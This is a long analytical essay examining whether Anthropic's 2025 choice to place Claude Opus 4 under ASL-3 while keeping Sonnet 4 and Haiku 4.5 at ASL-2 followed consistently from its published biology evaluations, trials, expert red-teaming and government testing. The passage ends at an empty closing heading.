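| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who described the tests | The institutes, in a technical report | Anthropic, in two paragraphs |
| Subjects | Biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, safeguards | CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, autonomy |
| Models used for comparison | Three, all named | Not stated |
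| Results in biology | US results published, UK results withheld | None published |

The US institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biology skills with five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, the public test that Anthropic later ran on the Claude 4 models. The model did significantly worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, cloning and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences. For the cloning and sequence questions, the institute gave the model biology software because the human experts had had access to such tools. The software significantly improved the model's results on sequences but had no clear effect on cloning.

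This suggests that the lack of such software in Anthropic's later LAB-Bench runs lowered the Claude 4 models' sequence scores more than their cloning scores. Outsiders can distinguish the two effects only because the US institute published the comparison.

The UK institute's cybersecurity tests are another useful example. Its specialists rated each task by the skill a person would need to complete it, from "technical non-expert" up to a well-resourced state. With ten attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the tasks at the non-expert level and 36% at the next level, that of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. The CBRN-3 threshold is also defined by a person's training, so biology results on a similar scale would be easier to relate to it than a score of 17 out of 33.

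Even so, the 2024 report would not have been enough to decide whether a model belonged under ASL-2. The US institute tested practical research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons. The UK institute withheld its biology findings. Both had limited time with the model, and they warned that users would probably find ways to get better results from it. They wrote that readers should not take their results to indicate whether any model was "safe or appropriate for release".

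*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions" about the state of AI safety. Governments may find such reactions uncomfortable, but the methods and scores were public, so anyone who thought the group had gone too far could check its argument against them.

### What the government testing supports

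Anthropic's documents show that government specialists examined Opus 4 before its release for the dangers covered by the policy. Anthropic therefore did not have to rely entirely on its own staff and contractors, and the government institutes had a chance to object if they found something alarming. The public does not know whether they objected or agreed with the company.

The government tests therefore support neither the claim that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 nor the claim that Sonnet 4 did not. It would be especially misleading to say that two governments had cleared Sonnet 4. Anthropic never claimed this, and the institutes' 2024 disclaimer suggests that they would not have issued such a verdict even if they had tested the model. On the public evidence, the clearance of Sonnet 4 rests on Anthropic's tests and on Deloitte's judgement as Anthropic summarised it.

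### Secrecy and outside checking

There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. An attacker could learn what to ask from a full account of where Opus 4 helped. Even a list of the steps where it failed would reveal which parts of a weapons project are hardest and where to seek human help. Government institutes evidently share this concern, since the UK institute withheld its biology findings in 2024 while publishing detailed results on hacking. It has continued to publish hacking results. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the institute reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed one of its simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10.

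In biology, the results that are safest to publish are often the least useful for this decision. For example, scores on a public test of laboratory skills are of little use to an attacker, but they are also weak evidence of whether a beginner could build a weapon. Publishing everything would be reckless, but outsiders couldn't check the main conclusion from the harmless results alone.

Much of what Anthropic left out, however, would not have helped an attacker. It could have disclosed how many specialists Deloitte used, whether they knew which model they were questioning, and whether the institutes tested Sonnet 4. It could also have stated whether the institutes thought its conclusions followed from the evidence, which is the kind of independent statement that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues later recommended in their reporting standard. Anthropic had already arranged to show the institutes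 nearly all of its report, so a short public statement from them would have required little additional disclosure.

Such a statement would have been more useful for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. Anthropic kept its evidence on both models secret, so it was asking the public to take its conclusions on trust. The conclusion about Sonnet 4 needed more outside checking because it spared the company the extra costs and restrictions that came with the conclusion about Opus 4, but Anthropic described less outside checking for Sonnet 4.

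The institutes' work with Anthropic is voluntary, so they cannot insist on testing a model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had released a new model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the UK institute, although comparable American organisations had received access. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the UK institute before launch. TNW had not independently verified the report, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision.

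## Why Sonnet 4 was cleared, and whether the line was principled

Anthropic published its scores in one document and its conclusions in three, but it never fully explained how the scores led to the conclusions. Readers have to reconstruct for themselves why the two models ended up under different standards.

### The argument for each model

For Opus 4, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic may keep a model at ASL-2 only if it can show that the model is sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold.
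2. Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on the virology tasks and in the trial of written plans, where its uplift came close to the acceptable limit. Deloitte's specialists also found it more worrying.
3. Several outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before.
4. Models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, and Anthropic had not finished assessing this one.
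5. Anthropic therefore could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so the model needed ASL-3.

This argument is hard to fault because it requires only doubt. In the system card, Anthropic wrote only that it could not rule out that further testing would show Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It did not have to find that the model was dangerous, or even that it probably was. If the trial was too small to measure anything, as a critic might argue, Anthropic had one more reason for doubt.

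The argument for Sonnet 4 needs more:

1. The same rule applies.
2. Sonnet 3.7 was sufficiently far below the threshold.
3. Sonnet 4 was only modestly better than Sonnet 3.7 at the tasks that matter for biological weapons.
4. That improvement was too small to use up the distance between Sonnet 3.7 and the threshold.
5. The more direct evidence agreed. Novices' uplift from Sonnet 4 was 1.70×, against a limit of 2.8×, and Deloitte did not think its improvements were large enough to increase harm.
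6. Sonnet 4 was therefore still far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2.

For Sonnet 4, doubt about the tests has the opposite effect. If the trial was too small to measure anything, its results cannot support clearing the model.

The weakest step in Anthropic's argument is its claim that Sonnet 4 "has not improved enough in the relevant capabilities" to need ASL-3, because it did not say how much improvement would have been enough. Anthropic also wrote that it had considered the trends it observed while the models trained, but it did not publish them. Those trends might have shown whether Sonnet 4 was still improving quickly at biology when its training ended.

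### How Anthropic described Sonnet 4

Anthropic's descriptions of Sonnet 4 differ in strength. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model's improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". A footnote in its report on the safeguards repeats the passage almost word for word, but says the improvements "did not approach" those thresholds.

The difference matters because the policy requires a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and only the footnote's wording matches that standard. A model with an uplift of 2.79× would remain below a limit of 2.8×, but it would have approached that limit.

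It is also unclear which thresholds Anthropic meant. If it meant the levels of concern for individual tests, even the weaker wording is wrong, because Sonnet 4 exceeded the level for the Virology Capabilities Test. If it meant the capability threshold in the policy, the sentence is a judgement about all the evidence, and no single score could contradict it. The second reading is more charitable and probably right, although Anthropic used nearly the same phrase, "the threshold of concern", for the pass mark on its 33 knowledge questions.

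Anthropic also reported that Deloitte had found Sonnet 4 "clearly below Claude Opus 4". This comparison does not by itself show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, because Anthropic said it did not know where Opus 4 stood. If Opus 4 was well past the threshold, Sonnet 4 could be clearly weaker and still be past it too.

Anthropic used its firmest wording in parentheses, near the start of its announcement. According to the copy on the Longterm Wiki, the company had "ruled out that Claude Sonnet 4 needs the ASL-3 Standard", just as it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. The tests and the specialist's report both suggested that Opus 4 was a long way from the ASL-4 threshold, but Sonnet 4's results for ASL-3 were mixed.

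Four months later, Anthropic grouped the models together, writing that people with "Claude 4 models—especially Claude Opus 4" had scored much higher than people with only the internet. It presented these results as a sign that AI could plausibly help a non-expert attacker. That is compatible with clearing Sonnet 4, since a model can give some help without giving significant help. But the description doesn't seem to fit a model that had not approached the threshold.

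### Four rules that could have produced the line

Anthropic did not publish a rule for combining its results, so one way to examine the decision is to ask which rules would have led to it. Four are plausible.

| Rule | Result for Opus 4 | Result for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the published cut-offs | Contradictory | Unresolved |
| Clear a model that closely resembles Sonnet 3.7 | ASL-3 | ASL-2 |
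| Follow the direction in which most of the evidence points | ASL-3 | ASL-2, with some tests disagreeing |
| Protect the next, most advanced model | ASL-3, whatever its results | Not covered, so Anthropic still has to clear it |

#### The published cut-offs

The published cut-offs alone cannot explain why Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4. Both models were within the acceptable limit in the uplift trial, so that trial would have cleared both. On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the mark at which Anthropic rules dangerous capability in, while Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone, where capability is neither ruled in nor ruled out. Both models scored in the middle zone on the other virology task.

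The 80% cut-off on the first virology task was the only one Anthropic published for ASL-3 that separated the two models. On every other test with a numerical or pass-or-fail cut-off, the models were either on the same side or both in between. Anthropic did not treat the 80% cut-off as decisive, since it never concluded that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability.

The 2.8× limit in the trial with novices would clear Opus 4, at 2.53×, as well as Sonnet 4. The limit alone therefore doesn't justify clearing only Sonnet 4, even if the trial counts as the additional evaluation that a middle-zone score on the virology tasks calls for. To separate the models, Anthropic needed a margin below the limit, and it never published one.

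#### Likeness to Sonnet 3.7

A rule based on similarity to Sonnet 3.7 fits the results much better. Sonnet 4 scored close to Sonnet 3.7 in the trial and on the virology tasks, and did worse on the Virology Capabilities Test. Deloitte also judged the two models to be close. Opus 4 scored well above both models in the trial and on the virology tasks.

Comparing the models also cancels out much of the error if Deloitte's rubric was too generous or the tasks were too easy, because either flaw affected all the models. Anthropic could therefore be more confident about the gap between two models than about how far either was from the threshold.

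But Sonnet 4's similarity to Sonnet 3.7 is a reason to clear it only if Anthropic was right to clear Sonnet 3.7. That model had also scored in the middle zone on a virology task and outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website analysing AI companies' safety tests, found a reason to worry about this in the system card for Sonnet 3.7. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he compared results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 24% for Sonnet 3.7 and 21% for the previous model, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had already got 51% from that previous model. Better elicitation appeared to matter far more than the difference between the models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed, and these tasks did not involve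 biology. But if something similar happened in the biology tests, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 would still have looked alike, and both would have been closer to the threshold than Anthropic thought.

The rule also lets small increases add up. Sonnet 4's uplift was about 11% higher than Sonnet 3.7's (1.70× against 1.53×). If each new model improved by the same proportion and Anthropic compared it only with the one before it, the sixth model after Sonnet 3.7 would have an uplift of about 2.9×, above the acceptable limit, even though each release would have looked like only a modest improvement.

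Anthropic knew about this problem, which it called a "frog-boiling effect" in the system card. For that reason, it declined to treat one set of biology questions as strong evidence against ASL-4 capability. It gave no such warning when it relied on much the same comparison to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. The policy's fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023, exists to prevent this kind of drift. The trial approximated that baseline by including a group with only the internet, but Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was similar to Sonnet 3.7 was a comparison with an earlier model.

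A practical defence of the rule is that anyone could already use Sonnet 3.7 at ASL-2, so a slightly better model at the same level would give an attacker only slightly more help. That may well be true, but Anthropic gave up this argument when it chose a fixed baseline.

#### Agreement among several kinds of evidence

Anthropic may instead have looked for agreement among its tests. Each test had serious weaknesses, but if the results from novices, specialists and automated tasks all suggest that one model is much more useful to an attacker than another, the evidence for that conclusion is stronger than any one test could provide.

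The evidence supports the line between the two models fairly well. The trial, Deloitte's sessions and the virology tasks all put Opus 4 well ahead. A result from outside the weapons tests adds slight support. Anthropic sent each finished model tens of thousands of prompts that plainly broke its rules. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43%, compared with 98.99% for Sonnet 4 and 98.96% for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributed Opus 4's slightly worse result partly to its greater ability on biological tasks. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. This result deserves little weight because the differences are tiny and reflect what a model is willing to do, whereas the policy concerns what it can do without its restrictions.

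Other tests, such as the knowledge questions and the DNA-screening test, did not separate the models. If all the tests were weighted equally, the case for treating the models differently would be weaker.

There is a good reason not to weight the tests equally. Anthropic's threat model concerns help over a long series of steps, and the evidence that separated the models most clearly came from extended work: two days of planning, three days of conversation, and virology projects that ran from design to protocols. Giving more weight to tests that resemble the threat would therefore support the line Anthropic drew. But Anthropic did not say it weighted the tests this way, and it is easy to find a sensible weighting once the results are known. The three sources were also not fully independent, because Deloitte contributed to all of them.

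More importantly, ten tests could all rank Opus 4 above Sonnet 4 without any of them showing that Sonnet 4 was safe. To show that, Anthropic had to rely on the two pieces of evidence that did more than compare the models: the 1.70× uplift and Deloitte's opinion that Sonnet 4's improvements would not increase harm.

#### The decision to protect the next model

The last rule explains Opus 4's status without reference to any test results. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic says it had decided earlier to put its "next, most advanced model" under stronger protections, whether or not they proved necessary. It wanted to be ready to apply them before they might be required, and to start early on the refinements it expected to need. In its announcement, Anthropic adds that the early decision let it concentrate on developing and testing the safeguards before it needed them.

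These are good reasons. Classifiers that have never been used with real users will block some harmless questions and miss some harmful ones, and it is better to find these errors before a model is certainly dangerous. It also makes sense to start with the most capable model, because it is the most likely to have an ability that the testers missed.

But the reasons concern Anthropic's readiness, not any difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 a month before Opus 4, Sonnet 4 would have been its newest and most advanced model for that month, and on a literal reading the decision would have put it under ASL-3. Yet it would have been no more useful to an attacker than the model Anthropic actually released at ASL-2.

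Whether a model is the "most advanced" is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Opus 4 was stronger overall, but Sonnet 4 consistently did better on one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, in which a model had to write software to improve a weaker model's performance. Sonnet 4's best score was 0.675, against 0.625 for Opus 4. Nobody could have known from the models' general ranking that Opus 4 would be so far ahead in virology.

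Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the company's fullest public explanation in an interview with Perrigo that *TIME* published on the day of the launch. He said someone might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous form of flu, and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He described Opus 4's performance in the trials with novices as "significantly greater" than that of Google search or earlier models. He said that if Anthropic was unsure whether it could rule out the risk, it wanted to "bias towards caution".

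Kaplan had also spoken to *TIME* earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finishing the safeguards. "We really don't want to impact customers," he said, adding that the company was trying to prepare in advance. Starting early also protected Anthropic's business, since missing safeguards could have delayed a release. Perrigo reported that Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year.

Perrigo's article does not mention Sonnet 4, and Kaplan's explanation fits that model less easily. If being unsure is enough to justify ASL-3, Anthropic's certainty about Sonnet 4 needs explaining, because the model had middling results on both virology tasks and scored better than the experts on another test.

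#### Two decisions

The record best supports the view that Anthropic made two separate decisions. It decided how to treat Opus 4 before it had the results, which then gave it a reason that was valid under the policy. It judged Sonnet 4 mainly on its similarity to Sonnet 3.7, with support from the trial and from Deloitte. The line between the two models seems to have come from these decisions rather than from a cutoff set beforehand.

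The line was principled in the sense that Anthropic asked the same question about both models under its policy, and the best available evidence gave more cause for concern about Opus 4. But no rule Anthropic had published beforehand would have led a reader to expect ASL-3 for a model at 2.53× and ASL-2 for a model at 1.70×.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman criticised the way AI companies interpret tests for dangerous capabilities, and he had three objections to Anthropic's case for Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave results and thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. It repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not mean that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. He also considered at least two of the thresholds "absurd", those for the trial with novices and for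 the knowledge questions. He made similar complaints about OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

He was right about the comparison with Opus 4, for the reasons given above. He was also largely right about the two thresholds, since the 5× mark could not be reached if scores were capped at 100%, and a model as knowledgeable as the specialists would usually have scored below 27 out of 33. The high thresholds did no harm for Opus 4, because Anthropic disregarded them and treated a lower result as too close. They mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic's description of its score on the knowledge questions as "well below the threshold of concern" is reassuring only if the threshold was set correctly.

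The most serious objection is that Anthropic did not identify which biology tests mattered most, although it promised in the system card to pay particular attention to the tests that "most strongly informed" its decisions. It evidently could have identified them, because in the section on AI research it described one set of tests as "load-bearing", meaning that its conclusion depended on them.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would much influence what companies do. Opus 4 is a partial example, because Anthropic had chosen its safeguards before the results were final. Sonnet 4 is harder to classify. If it had done as well as Opus 4 on the tests, the policy would have required ASL-3, and Anthropic focused its testing on that question. Only Anthropic could say whether a somewhat higher score would have changed the outcome.

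#### Secrecy as a defence

The decision might look inconsistent only because the public report is incomplete. Anthropic withheld some of its CBRN thresholds and results because they were sensitive, so the published thresholds may be only some of those it used.

This could be true, and outsiders cannot test it, but it does not answer the main objection. Anthropic had already published a list of its tests with descriptions, so saying which three or four were decisive would not have helped an attacker. Ho and Berg came to a similar view of the system cards they studied. They accepted that some secrecy was justified but thought it unlikely to fully explain the omissions, because companies also left out harmless details. They added in a note that one could call Anthropic's process for activating ASL-3 "rather opaque".

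#### The burden of proof

A second reply is that the policy puts the burden of proof on clearing a model. On this view, Anthropic did not have to show that Opus 4 was dangerous, so it is unfair to criticise the company for lacking a convincing threshold for danger.

This succeeds as a defence of the decision on Opus 4. Ho and Berg reasoned in much the same way. They wrote that a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk but a good score is ambiguous, and they considered that ambiguity enough to largely justify ASL-3.

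The criticism is stronger for Sonnet 4 because of the burden of proof. Anthropic had to show that this model was far enough below the threshold, and Sonnet 4 had also produced some of the good scores that Ho and Berg considered ambiguous. They did not assess Sonnet 4's clearance separately, but anyone who accepts their argument for protecting Opus 4 needs a further reason for not protecting Sonnet 4, which has to come from the trial or Deloitte's judgement.

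#### A line has to go somewhere

The most persuasive reply is that usefulness to an attacker is a matter of degree, so wherever a company draws the line, it will treat some fairly similar models differently. That alone does not make the line arbitrary.

The results give this reply some support, because a limit is easier to defend when the two models' scores are far apart. Anthropic would have reached the same two decisions if its unpublished limit on uplift was anywhere between 1.70× and 2.53×, so it did not need to know the right limit exactly. The scores were also far apart on the first virology task (0.55 and 0.83), though much closer on the second (0.635 and 0.720).

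It still matters whether the whole gap between the two models was in the right place, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Kaplan told *TIME* that most terrorist attacks might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions, which suggests a strict standard. If the possible harm is that large, even a small chance that Sonnet 4 gives significant help might justify protecting it.

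Anthropic could probably have used its ASL-3 classifiers on Sonnet 4 as well, without saying that the model needed the full ASL-3 Standard. Before the launch, it had tested the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 by paying outsiders to find ways past them, and it expected them to require only a moderate amount of extra computing.

There were reasons not to apply the stronger protections to Sonnet 4. It was the cheaper model and the only one of the two available to free users, so mistaken refusals might have affected many more people. A catastrophe was also much less likely than Sonnet 4 exceeding the limit, because it would also require someone to attempt an attack and succeed at every other stage. And Sonnet 4 had some protection under ASL-2. Perrigo reported that earlier versions of Claude had used similar classifiers under that standard, although Anthropic said the new ones were better at recognising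 someone trying to build a biological weapon. Anthropic may have weighed all this and decided that the extra protection did not justify its drawbacks, but it did not publish such a calculation, so readers cannot tell what level of risk it accepted.

Some reliance on judgement is unavoidable, and it continued after these two models. In 2026, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about a later model and a higher threshold, but found that it depended "inordinately" on subjective assessments by a few experts.

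### What would have made the line checkable

Stein-Perlman thought companies could make an easy improvement by explaining how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues made this part of their reporting standard. They ask companies to state which results would have overturned a conclusion ("falsification" conditions) and whether they registered those conditions before testing.

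For Sonnet 4, it might have been enough for Anthropic to write one sentence before the trial, saying it would use ASL-3 for any model whose uplift was above 2× or that Deloitte thought would meaningfully increase the risk. Readers might have disagreed with the figure, but they could have seen that Opus 4 met the condition and Sonnet 4 did not. They would also have noticed that Sonnet 3.7 had originally scored about 2.1×, and could have asked why it was at ASL-2 before Deloitte revised its rubric. If the figure was too sensitive to publish, Anthropic could have given it to one of the government institutes in advance and asked the institute to confirm afterwards that the company had kept to it.

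Anthropic could also have filled the most obvious gap in the evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 by repeating the trial with the finished model, since the novices had used an earlier and probably weaker version. It wrote in the system card that it planned further analysis and testing, but when it discussed the trial again in September 2025, it reported no new result for the finished model. It also did not publish an additional evaluation of Sonnet 4's middling virology scores, or explain which of its other tests it counted as that evaluation.

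The standard requires a company to report how long it allowed for interpreting the results before it released the model. Anthropic called the trial results for Sonnet 4 "initial", so it would help to know whether its reviewers had weeks to consider them or only a day or two. The standard also requires a company to report any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Anthropic did not say whether its Alignment Stress Testing team, which reviewed the final report, agreed that Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2.

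## Whether other models were judged by the same test

If Anthropic had a principled reason for treating Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently, the same reason should explain how it classified the models it released before and after them. In 2025 it kept three Claude models at ASL-2: Sonnet 3.7 in February, Sonnet 4 in May and Haiku 4.5 in October. It put four under ASL-3: Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November.

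### Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 largely because it resembled Sonnet 3.7, so the decision relied on the company's earlier assessment of that model. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that Sonnet 3.7 gave better advice than its predecessors on key steps towards a weapon, but still made several critical errors over a whole project. Some of Deloitte's experts thought the model failed too often for anyone to succeed with it from start to finish, while others pointed to notable improvements in certain areas. Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds.

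Several scores were already in a middle range. In the trial of written plans, the two groups with the model averaged 50% and 57%, in the lower part of the range between the marks Anthropic had set in advance (50% and 80%). The score on the virology task (69.7%) was also in the middle. The model had beaten the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic made that average its level of concern three months later. The main reassuring results were the uplift, about 2.1× on the original rubric, and the knowledge questions.

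Anthropic was consistent in that Sonnet 4's results had much the same pattern as Sonnet 3.7's and it reached the same conclusion about both models. But Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic used for comparison in May, had itself been hard to judge. Its first results "revealed complex patterns in model capabilities", and the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team went through several extra rounds of criticism before they finished. Anthropic also saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". It could still clear Sonnet 3.7 because the policy's test concerns what outsiders could add to an existing model, and a new model can improve by more than that. But Anthropic thought a single new model might improve enough to reach the threshold, so Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2 only if it had improved by much less.

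For both Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the people in the trial used an earlier snapshot of the model. Anthropic handled this better for Sonnet 3.7 in February, when it checked that the final model's automated scores were within the range of the snapshot's scores. For Sonnet 4, it thought the snapshot was probably weaker than the model it released.

### Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5

Opus 4.1 was a small update to Opus 4, and Anthropic again applied ASL-3 as a precaution, according to its *System Card Addendum* (2025). Because the update was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 under the policy, Anthropic did not have to assess it again. It voluntarily ran automated tests, but no new trials with people, expert red-teaming or government testing. Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and 0.67 on the two long-form virology tasks, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for Opus 4, so both models were above the 80% mark on the first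 task and in the middle zone on the second.

Opus 4.1 inherited its safety level from Opus 4, so its release hardly tests the ASL-3 threshold. Its scores still help show how much the tests vary. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are nearly identical, yet they differed by 0.05 on the second virology task. In May, the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on that task had been only 0.085. The first task separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 much more convincingly.

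Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the direct successor to Sonnet 4, under ASL-3 in September 2025, and did the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The level therefore did not simply depend on whether a model was a Sonnet or an Opus. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 out of ASL-3 to avoid the inconvenience of stricter safeguards on its cheaper and more widely used models. But by September the classifiers had been running on Opus 4 for four months, so extending them to another model was probably easier than it would have been in May.

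### Haiku 4.5, the closest parallel to Sonnet 4

Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, is the best check on how Anthropic treated Sonnet 4. Anthropic kept Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 because it scored no higher than Sonnet 4 "on the majority of our ASL-3 biological evaluations". The table gives the scores Anthropic reported in October 2025, except for Opus 4.1's scores on the second virology task and LAB-Bench, which are from August.

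| Test | Haiku 4.5 (ASL-2) | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Opus 4.1 (ASL-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1, overall | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Sequence design | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Protocol design | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Virology task 2, overall | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Sequence design | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Protocol design | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.32 | 0.36 | Not given |
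| LAB-Bench, average of four parts | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 was "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five ASL-3 tests, though only the gap on the second virology task is large. The two models scored almost the same on LAB-Bench, because Haiku 4.5 read figures better but scored slightly lower on the other three parts. Anthropic called them comparable on the DNA-screening test.

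On the first virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, just short of the 80% rule-in mark that Anthropic had published in May and closer to Opus 4.1's score than to Sonnet 4's. It also outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, as Sonnet 4 had. These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the model "remained well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern".

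Anthropic addressed the high score by pointing out that Haiku 4.5 had done very badly at sequence design on the second task, which suggested that the model "was not robustly capable" at such work. This is a fair argument, since a score of 0.17 is far below the 50% rule-out mark. Sonnet 4 never failed either virology task in this way, so by Anthropic's published cut-offs the case for ASL-2 was stronger for Haiku 4.5. But the two tasks concern different pathogens, and a model could reach the CBRN-3 threshold without being useful for every pathogen, so failing one task does not cancel a high score on the other.

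Opus 4.1's lead over the two ASL-2 models comes entirely from sequence design. On both protocol design tasks, all three models scored between 0.79 and 0.88, and the ASL-2 models did slightly better than Opus 4.1. Sequence design is a rather narrow basis for a judgement about beginners, who would also need help with the laboratory work that protocols describe.

Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4 also changed. In May it reported 0.55 and 0.635 for the two virology tasks, and in October it reported 0.60 and 0.58 without explaining the difference. Both sets are in the middle zone, so the cut-offs apply to Sonnet 4 in the same way.

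The bigger difference from May is that Anthropic sought neither a trial with novices nor Deloitte's opinion for Haiku 4.5, though it had needed both to clear Sonnet 4. It also did not ask its government partners to test Haiku 4.5 before release, because it did not consider the model a frontier one. The only evidence from people that supported clearing Haiku 4.5 was about Sonnet 4, and Anthropic applied it to Haiku 4.5 because the two models had similar automated scores. Sonnet 4's own clearance had relied on Sonnet 3.7, which had performed about as well as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the trial of written plans.

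Such a chain is less worrying when the new model is the weaker one. If a company has properly cleared a model, anything less capable should be safe too, and Haiku 4.5 was mostly no better than Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 was slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several tests, and small increases like these can add up along the chain. Anthropic's October criterion would not have cleared Sonnet 4 in May, because it required the new model to do no better than the old one on a majority of the automated ASL-3 tests. Sonnet 4 met that standard on three of the six, if the DNA-screening result counts as equal.

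### Opus 4.5 and the next threshold

In November 2025 Anthropic put Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", and no longer called the decision a precaution. The phrase could mean that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but Anthropic did not say so, and the sentence that follows it is about strong performance in general. By then the company was more concerned with CBRN-4, the threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

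Anthropic determined that Opus 4.5 did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold, but in a trial with experts, the model was "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier ones. Participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, though their remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable. Anthropic wrote that the rule-out was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like", and that clearly ruling out the threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

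Opus 4 was in a similar position six months earlier. In both cases, the new model did much better in a trial with people, every participant still made critical mistakes, and Anthropic was unsure. That doubt was enough to require a stricter standard for Opus 4 but not for Opus 4.5.

Some differences might justify this. Anthropic had not finished assessing Opus 4, but it did reach a determination on Opus 4.5. Much of its doubt about CBRN-4 also came from not knowing enough about state weapons programmes, partly because the information is restricted, and no test score could have removed that doubt. But version 2.2 of the policy, which was still in force, required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. "Does not cross" is a weaker claim, and if a test result just short of the limit had been enough, Opus 4 would have been cleared too.

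The burden of the stricter standard may explain more. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready in May 2025, but it had nothing comparable for the level above. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's work on the next version of the policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally if it had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or the higher of its thresholds for AI research. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, and he did not mention Opus 4.5 in this context.

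Anthropic's treatment of its lower threshold for AI research fits this explanation. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the benchmark scores above which Anthropic could no longer easily rule that threshold out, so the company also relied on an employee survey and on employees' impressions of the model. A model past the threshold would require, among other things, an argument that it would not do serious harm by pursuing its own goals, which was practical for Anthropic to write. The company therefore promised a report making that argument for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which would let it comply "without making difficult calls about edge cases". It had done much the same with Opus 4, adopting the safeguards without settling whether the model needed them.

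### No verdict on Opus 4

Anthropic promised further testing of Opus 4 at launch but appears never to have published a conclusion from it. In August 2025 it still described the protections on Opus 4 as precautionary, and it retired the model in June 2026. It also does not appear to have reconsidered its decision on Sonnet 4. The October scores come closest to a reassessment, but Anthropic published them to support a decision about another model.

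The closest thing to a verdict came from Karnofsky, who wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. He wrote that more than nine months later, after much further work, Anthropic still lacked "compelling evidence that it is high either". He said this work included a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come. He may have meant the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which appeared the same month.

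His remark is about the risk in general and does not establish whether Opus 4 was above the threshold, but it helps explain the absence of a verdict. Anthropic would not have lifted the protections just because it lacked evidence that Opus 4 was above the threshold. The company also had little reason to keep investigating, because later models were more capable and would have needed the classifiers anyway.

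### Version 3.0 and the grey zone

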